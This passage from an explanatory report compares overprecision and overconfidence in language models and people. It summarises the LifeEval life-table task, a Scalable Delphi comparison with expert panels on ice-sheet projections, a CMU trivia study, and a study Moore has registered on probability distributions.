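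Michael and colleagues tested models on judging a given range, which people do better than producing one. In their LifeEval task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. Life tables supplied the true probability. Five reasoning models were 53.5 percent confident on average, and the true probability averaged 54.2 percent. Six ordinary chat models were 66.5 percent confident on average, and the true probability averaged 52.8 percent.

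Reasoning models did well on average, but the 11 models as a group were too confident about narrow ranges and not confident enough about wide ones. Their average confidence that a guess was within one year of the truth was 34 percent, when the true figure was 10 percent. For 20 years, it was 81 percent, when the true figure was 92 percent. The study's other tests measure confidence in chosen or supplied answers, mostly to multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. None of them requires a model to set its own bounds, so the study can't show whether models, like people, do worse when they have to.

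### The same questions for people and models

A fair comparison would ask people and language models the same questions, in the same words and at the same stated coverage, and would use only questions with known answers. No published study seems to do all of this.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes close to testing this. It compares panels of language models with panels of human experts. One comparison uses a study in which 22 specialists gave 5 and 95 percent quantiles for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise. Some of those projections run to the year 2300, so they can show whether models are as uncertain as experts, but not whose level of uncertainty is right. The specialists' study used Cooke's method, which also includes questions with known answers. Giving models those questions would test their intervals directly, unless the answers were in their training data.

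Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that gave people and four language models the same trivia questions, forecasts and picture-guessing game. Both groups expected to do better than they did, and only the people adjusted their estimates afterward. But the study asked them to estimate their own performance, so it measured overestimation instead of overprecision.

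Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, has registered a study that would measure overprecision in people and language models. Each will give a probability distribution, and Moore will compare its spread with that of the true distribution. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The measure counts a distribution as overprecise only if it is narrower than the true one, so it would miss the visitor in the earlier bus example, whose distribution was wider than the true one but still too narrow for someone who knew so little about the routes.
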